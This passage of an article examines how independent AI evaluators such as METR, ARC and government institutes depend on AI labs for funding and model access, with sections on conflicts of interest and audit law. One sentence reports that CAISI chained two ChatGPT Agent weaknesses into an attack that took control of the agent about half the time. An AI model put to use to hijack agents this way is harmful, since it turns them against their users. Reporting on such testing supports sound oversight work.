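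In his resignation post, Brundage wrote that OpenAI had offered his next project funding, free credits and early access to its models, and would have no right to review his work before publication. He appreciated the offer but had not decided whether to accept it, because support from OpenAI might compromise his independence or the appearance of it. He planned to weigh that risk against the work the support would make possible. AVERI, which he founded later, has a policy of accepting credits but not cash.

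That is a sensible line to draw, though free credits are still worth something. An evaluator might run thousands of tests on an expensive model, and a company could withdraw the credits after a critical report. METR, with commitments of about $71 million, could probably replace the credits with its own money, but only the developer can provide early access to an unreleased model. The rules on payment therefore remove financial dependence, which matters less than dependence on access.

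Personal ties are harder to write rules about. Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, was helping to run Open Philanthropy when it paid for some of ARC's early work. ARC was testing Anthropic's models at the time. This doesn't show that anyone influenced a test, but an accounting firm would have to consider such a connection carefully. Anthropic now requires its evaluators to be independent, for example by not holding its shares or receiving funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Former employees also create ties. Joe Benton left Anthropic for METR, which now has staff inside Anthropic. His knowledge of the company is useful, but he may judge his old colleagues more kindly or more harshly than a stranger would.

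If audits became routine, donations would probably not cover them. Brundage has raised the idea of pooled industry funding, in which companies pay into a common fund instead of each hiring its own auditor. An auditor paid that way would lose less by criticizing one company. Brundage also worried in his launch post that growing demand could lead auditors to produce "zillions of low-grade audits" to meet deadlines and make a profit.

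### Paul Christiano's later posts

Christiano's later career raises the hardest questions about personal ties. In 2023 he ran ARC, whose evaluation team had tested Claude, and also sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He left the trust in April 2024 to lead AI safety work at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He worked there on evaluating frontier models.

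In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's for-profit company. He also joined its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation says he is only a non-voting observer on the for-profit company's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reports that he joined both boards and omits that limit. He remains a senior adviser at CAISI and runs ARC.

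One could argue that Christiano's appointment is capture. His reputation as an outsider now supports OpenAI's own governance, and the Foundation's announcement called him "an independent voice on whether the industry’s safeguards are adequate". At CAISI, he must recuse himself from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations, so the government loses his help with some of the work he is best known for. The Foundation also owns a large stake in the company, so it could lose money if its committee delays a product. The appointment is also a plausible example of the "social cover" that Christiano worried about in 2021.

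The argument that this is influence starts from the fact that METR cannot make a company act on its findings. As a committee member, Christiano can question managers about models that no evaluator has seen, and he has a vote on the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a model's release until it was satisfied about safety. The role is also consistent with his earlier career. ARC's first plan depended on working with the labs, and when he joined Anthropic's trust, he agreed to help oversee a developer from within its governing structure.

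The influence case explains his motives better, and little in his record suggests that he would keep quiet to please a company. But he can't both sit on OpenAI's oversight committee and judge the company as an outsider, and his recusal at CAISI reflects this. METR is largely unaffected because he no longer has a role there. ARC now has a director with a duty to a frontier developer, which would be a serious problem if ARC still tested models but matters much less now that it works on proving theorems.

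The three researchers OpenAI fired addressed their October letter to several bodies, including the committee Christiano had joined the month before. The committee's response to complaints like theirs will be better evidence of his influence than his title.

### What the law asks of outside auditors

A legal right of access would remove much of the labs' leverage over evaluators. California's SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed and Kokotajlo defended, would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 to check that they were complying with the law. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. An early version of its successor, SB 53, also included yearly audits, starting in 2030, but legislators removed them before Newsom signed the law in September 2025. Under SB 53, large developers must publish their safety frameworks and disclose how far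 they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. Illinois's SB 315 and the proposed FRONTIER Act also address outside auditing.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed in late September 2026, lists independent evaluation as one of four safety measures. The one-page accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and it contains nothing about how evaluators should work or what they may see. Companies can therefore satisfy it in very different ways. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, without mentioning Altman's earlier pledge. Anthropic can claim the same for its arrangement with METR, which gives METR considerably more access.

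Government testers also depend on the companies' consent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute as voluntary. The arrangement produced useful results. CAISI found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent and combined them with an attack that took control of the AI agent about half the time. But even government testers have little leverage when the company can turn them away.

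Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that without agreed standards the labs could control the access that evaluators depend on, which gives the labs leverage over what gets reported. Brundage has suggested that governments could require audits when they buy AI systems for health or defence, and that insurers could charge less to companies that pass them. He also wants legal protection for auditors who find "things that companies don’t want to hear about". With that protection, and a right to return, METR and Redwood would have had much less reason to worry about how other developers would react to the Hugging Face report.
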